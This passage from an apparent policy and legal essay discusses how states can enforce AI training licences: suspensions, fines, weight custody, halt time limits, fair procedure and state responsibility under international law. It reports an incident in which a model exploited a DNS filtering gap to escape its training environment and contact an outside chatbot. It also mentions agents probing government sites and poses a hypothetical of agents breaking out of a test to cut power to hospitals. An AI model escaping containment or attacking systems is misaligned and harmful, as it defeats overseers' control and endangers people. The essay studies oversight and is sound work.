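The Commission describes Article 6(3) as dealing with operators that fail to comply with "the requirement of authorization", which includes developers that never applied for authorization. The paragraph itself mentions only the terms of an authorization. Even if it covers only breaches of those terms, a State that knowingly let an unlicensed run continue would hardly be requiring authorization under paragraph 1(a).

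### Choosing a response

| Response | When it fits | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Correction order with a deadline | A late report or an incomplete log | It depends on the developer's cooperation |
| Closer inspection, such as daily logs or an extra hold point | Records that do not add up, or repeated small breaches | Training continues in the meantime |
| Suspension | A missed hold point, an exceeded compute limit or weakened containment | The saved weights still exist |
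| Fine | A deliberate or repeated breach | It does not make the model any safer |
| Termination | Serious deception, or a danger the developer cannot control | The weights still exist |
| Custody or deletion of the weights | A dangerous model that the developer cannot be trusted to keep | There may be hidden copies |

The regulator need not take enforcement measures in order. If a model has escaped its test environment, the regulator should order a suspension first and send letters later.

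When a training run exceeds its compute limit, the developer can wait to stop until the next checkpoint, or saved copy of the weights, and lose almost no work. The developer should stop at once if the model is attacking someone's systems, even though this loses the work done since the last checkpoint. Repeating an hour's work on the 100,000 chips in the earlier example would cost about $200,000.

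Fines have to be large to deter developers at this scale. California's SB 53 caps its civil penalty at $1 million per violation, which would pay for five hours on those chips. S. 2938's minimum fine of $1 million a day is about a fifth of the chips' daily rental cost. A developer in a close race might pay fines of that size. The EU can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, or $1.5 billion for a company with sales of $50 billion. Prison terms like those in H.R. 10538 might worry executives more, but a prosecution can take years.

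### Ending a licence does not remove the model

After a State withdraws permission to train, the developer still has the weights from its last checkpoint, and probably from many earlier ones. Running a model takes far less hardware than training it. The one-terabyte model described earlier would fit in the memory of about a dozen high-end chips, so even a developer that had lost its 100,000-chip cluster could run it.

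The State has to specify what happens to the model's weights if it terminates the licence. If the licence covers the whole project, including testing, internal use and storage, termination also ends permission for those activities. If it covers only training, the regulator needs a separate power over the finished model.

Under a custody order, the developer could encrypt the weights and give the regulator part of the key, so that neither could run the model alone. Inspectors would check the logs for other copies. The State could instead order deletion, but nobody can prove that the last copy is gone, and deletion destroys evidence of what the model could do. It makes most sense when the weights are dangerous enough that the risk of theft outweighs their value as evidence.

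In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, to delete face recognition models it had developed with users' photos. That was a remedy for misuse of personal data, but the same reasoning, that a company should not keep what it gained from a breach, would apply to a model trained without authorization.

### How quickly can a developer stop a run?

An incident at OpenAI in September 2026 suggests that stopping a training run can be harder than it sounds. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), an internal research model was working on a question in a restricted training environment on 20 September when it found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. The model used the gap to contact an outside chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes,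 and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models and stopped running them with tools. It decided not to resume training the model that had escaped and planned a new run instead.

Condon (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its latest models after agents probed US government sites, and that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". No government ordered the pause. The company set the test for restarting and would itself decide when it had passed. President Trump said that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Under a licence, the regulator would have had to agree before training resumed.

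Besides the 35-second halt system described earlier, OpenAI now has jobs stop automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports. The two measures are a big improvement if they work under pressure. But the 35 seconds begin with the order, and in September most of the delay came before anyone stopped the run. A licence should set separate time limits for detecting a problem, ordering a halt and carrying it out. It should also let the regulator order a halt itself and test the system with unannounced drills.

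Leaving pauses to the companies also carries an antitrust risk. TechSpot links an antitrust lawsuit to OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's public support for Amodei's call for slower development. A developer ordered to stop by a regulator does not need an understanding with its rivals.

### The order against Anthropic's models

The US government has shown that it can take a finished model out of use within hours. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company received an export control directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. The directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by cutting off every customer, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company was doing so by late that evening. Amazon's cloud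 business said Anthropic had also asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions" (LBC, 2026).

The order is the closest American example of an emergency shutdown, although it did not enforce a licence, since Anthropic had none, or stop the company from training. The procedure was poor. Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and that officials provided only verbal evidence of a possible way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It also says other public models could find the same minor software flaws without a bypass. Outsiders could not check the company's account against the order, which the government had not published when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) appeared.

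Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, recounts that security researchers at Amazon reportedly found the weakness behind the order and that Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary about it. It is also unclear whether anyone independent checked the claim. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June, after 18 days. By then a customer, Legion LegalTech, had sued, arguing that no statute authorized the order and that losing the model was harming its business.

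### What a fair procedure needs

Anthropic objected to the process. It says the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a statute that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. A licensing law could meet that standard without slowing the regulator.

When a regulator issues an enforcement order, it should state in writing which condition the developer broke and the evidence for that finding. If the details would help an attacker, the regulator can give them to the developer in confidence and publish a summary. The developer should normally be able to reply before the regulator decides, or afterwards in an emergency.

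Rasser proposes a 72-hour emergency review, followed by a temporary order and a full written decision within 30 days. Rasser argues that three days is enough, although developers spend months testing their own models, because the agency would only have to check one specific claim against test results it already held. This argument is convincing for a suspected weakness in a released model, but a 72-hour review is too slow for an escape during training, when even two and a half hours is a long time. In that case the regulator should stop the run first and use the 72 hours to decide whether stopping it was right.

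Under American aviation law, the Federal Aviation Administration can suspend a pilot's or airline's certificate immediately if it finds an emergency. The holder then has 48 hours to challenge that finding with a separate safety board, which must rule within five days.

Under Rasser's plan, the burden of proof stays with the government, and an order lapses if officials miss their deadline. This would protect developers from indefinite suspensions like the one Anthropic feared. But if an understaffed agency missed a deadline, a dangerous run could restart before anyone had fixed the problem, and the State might then breach Article 6(3). For training, a better rule would be that the case goes straight to a court if officials miss the deadline, and the court could lift or extend the suspension.

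### When the company's breach becomes the State's own

Due diligence is a duty of effort, so a State does not automatically breach international law when a developer breaches its licence or when harm occurs abroad.

The State may be responsible if it never required a licence, had no serious means of checking compliance, or knew of a breach and did nothing about it. In *Pulp Mills*, the International Court of Justice said that due diligence includes vigilance in enforcing the rules and monitoring private operators. A strict AI statute would therefore be a weak defence if nobody enforced it. Failure to act on a known breach is often the easiest failure to prove, since the regulator's files will show when it found out.

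Another State can complain before any harm occurs. Article 6(3) requires the State of origin to act once the developer breaks the terms, so failing to act can be a breach. The Commission adds that a State's failure to prevent harm does not make the activity unlawful. An affected State could demand that the State of origin enforce the licence without having to argue that AI training is illegal.

The affected State would have to prove its case, since the International Law Commission dropped the June 2001 draft's heavier burden on the State of origin. In *Pulp Mills*, the court held that the precautionary approach did not reverse the burden of proof. But in the earlier *Corfu Channel* case, it recognized that a State may be unable to get direct proof from territory another State controls, and may then rely more freely on circumstantial evidence. For AI, such evidence could include a sudden jump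 in a data centre's power use. If the dispute reaches a fact-finding commission under Article 19, the International Law Commission expects that body will usually be able to hear witnesses and visit sites.

People harmed abroad may also have claims against the developer. Article 15 bars the State of origin from denying them equal access to its courts because of their nationality, where they live or where the injury happened. If a local hospital could sue over an AI attack, a foreign hospital must be able to sue too.

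### Warning other States

Article 17 requires the State of origin to warn other States of an emergency "without delay", which the Commission defines as immediately after the State learns of it. It must use the fastest means it has and pass on all relevant information available.

An emergency need not be a complete surprise, and the Commission intends warnings to arrive early enough for other States to act. If someone steals the weights of a model that is good at hacking power grids, the State should warn other States before the thief uses the model.

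An AI warning could follow the pattern of the 1986 convention on notification of nuclear accidents. Under that convention, a State reports the time and place of the accident, the facility involved, the cause, how the accident is likely to develop and the protective measures taken. The warning could identify the model, the systems it had reached, its method of attack, any copies still running and the steps that had stopped it elsewhere.

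Officials may hesitate to issue an emergency warning because they fear revealing trade secrets or admitting fault. The Commission describes the secrecy exception in Article 14 as applying to information under Articles 8, 12 and 13, which suggests that it does not cover emergency warnings. The Commission also says that emergency measures are without prejudice to claims of liability, so a warning should not count as an admission of fault.

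### A month without action

Suppose the developer in the earlier example has a licence for 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It reaches the limit on 8 April 2027 and keeps training. On 12 April the regulator receives chip records showing about 3.14 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 5% over the limit. It files the records and takes no other action. On 12 May, when the total has reached about 4.2 × 10²⁶, agents running the model break out of a test and cut the power to two hospitals abroad, and patients die.

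For the first four days, only the developer was clearly at fault. Even on 12 April the regulator had a reason not to revoke the licence immediately, because a 5% excess could come from an error in estimating how busy the chips were. But it could have demanded the training logs that day and suspended the run within perhaps a week. Instead, the State did nothing for a month, which breached Article 6(3) before anyone was hurt. After the attack, the affected State could also argue that the State of origin had failed to take all appropriate measures under Article 3.

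If the regulator had suspended the run promptly and the developer had secretly continued it, the State would have a much better defence, even if the same number of people had died. In either case, the State would have to warn other States as soon as it learned of the attack.

To receive compensation, the affected State must also show that the regulator's inaction caused its loss. In 2007 the International Court of Justice found that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent genocide at Srebrenica, but it awarded no financial compensation because it could not conclude with enough certainty that action by Serbia would have averted the killings. The State of origin could similarly argue that the model was already able to attack the hospitals when it reached its licensed limit, and that suspending the training would not have removed that ability.

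Experts could test the saved copies to help determine whether the excess training made the attack possible. If the mid-April version cannot carry out the attack, the dangerous skill probably came from training that the regulator should have stopped. If it can, the affected State's claim based on the excess training is weaker, and the State would have to show that the regulator should also have stopped the developer from using the model.
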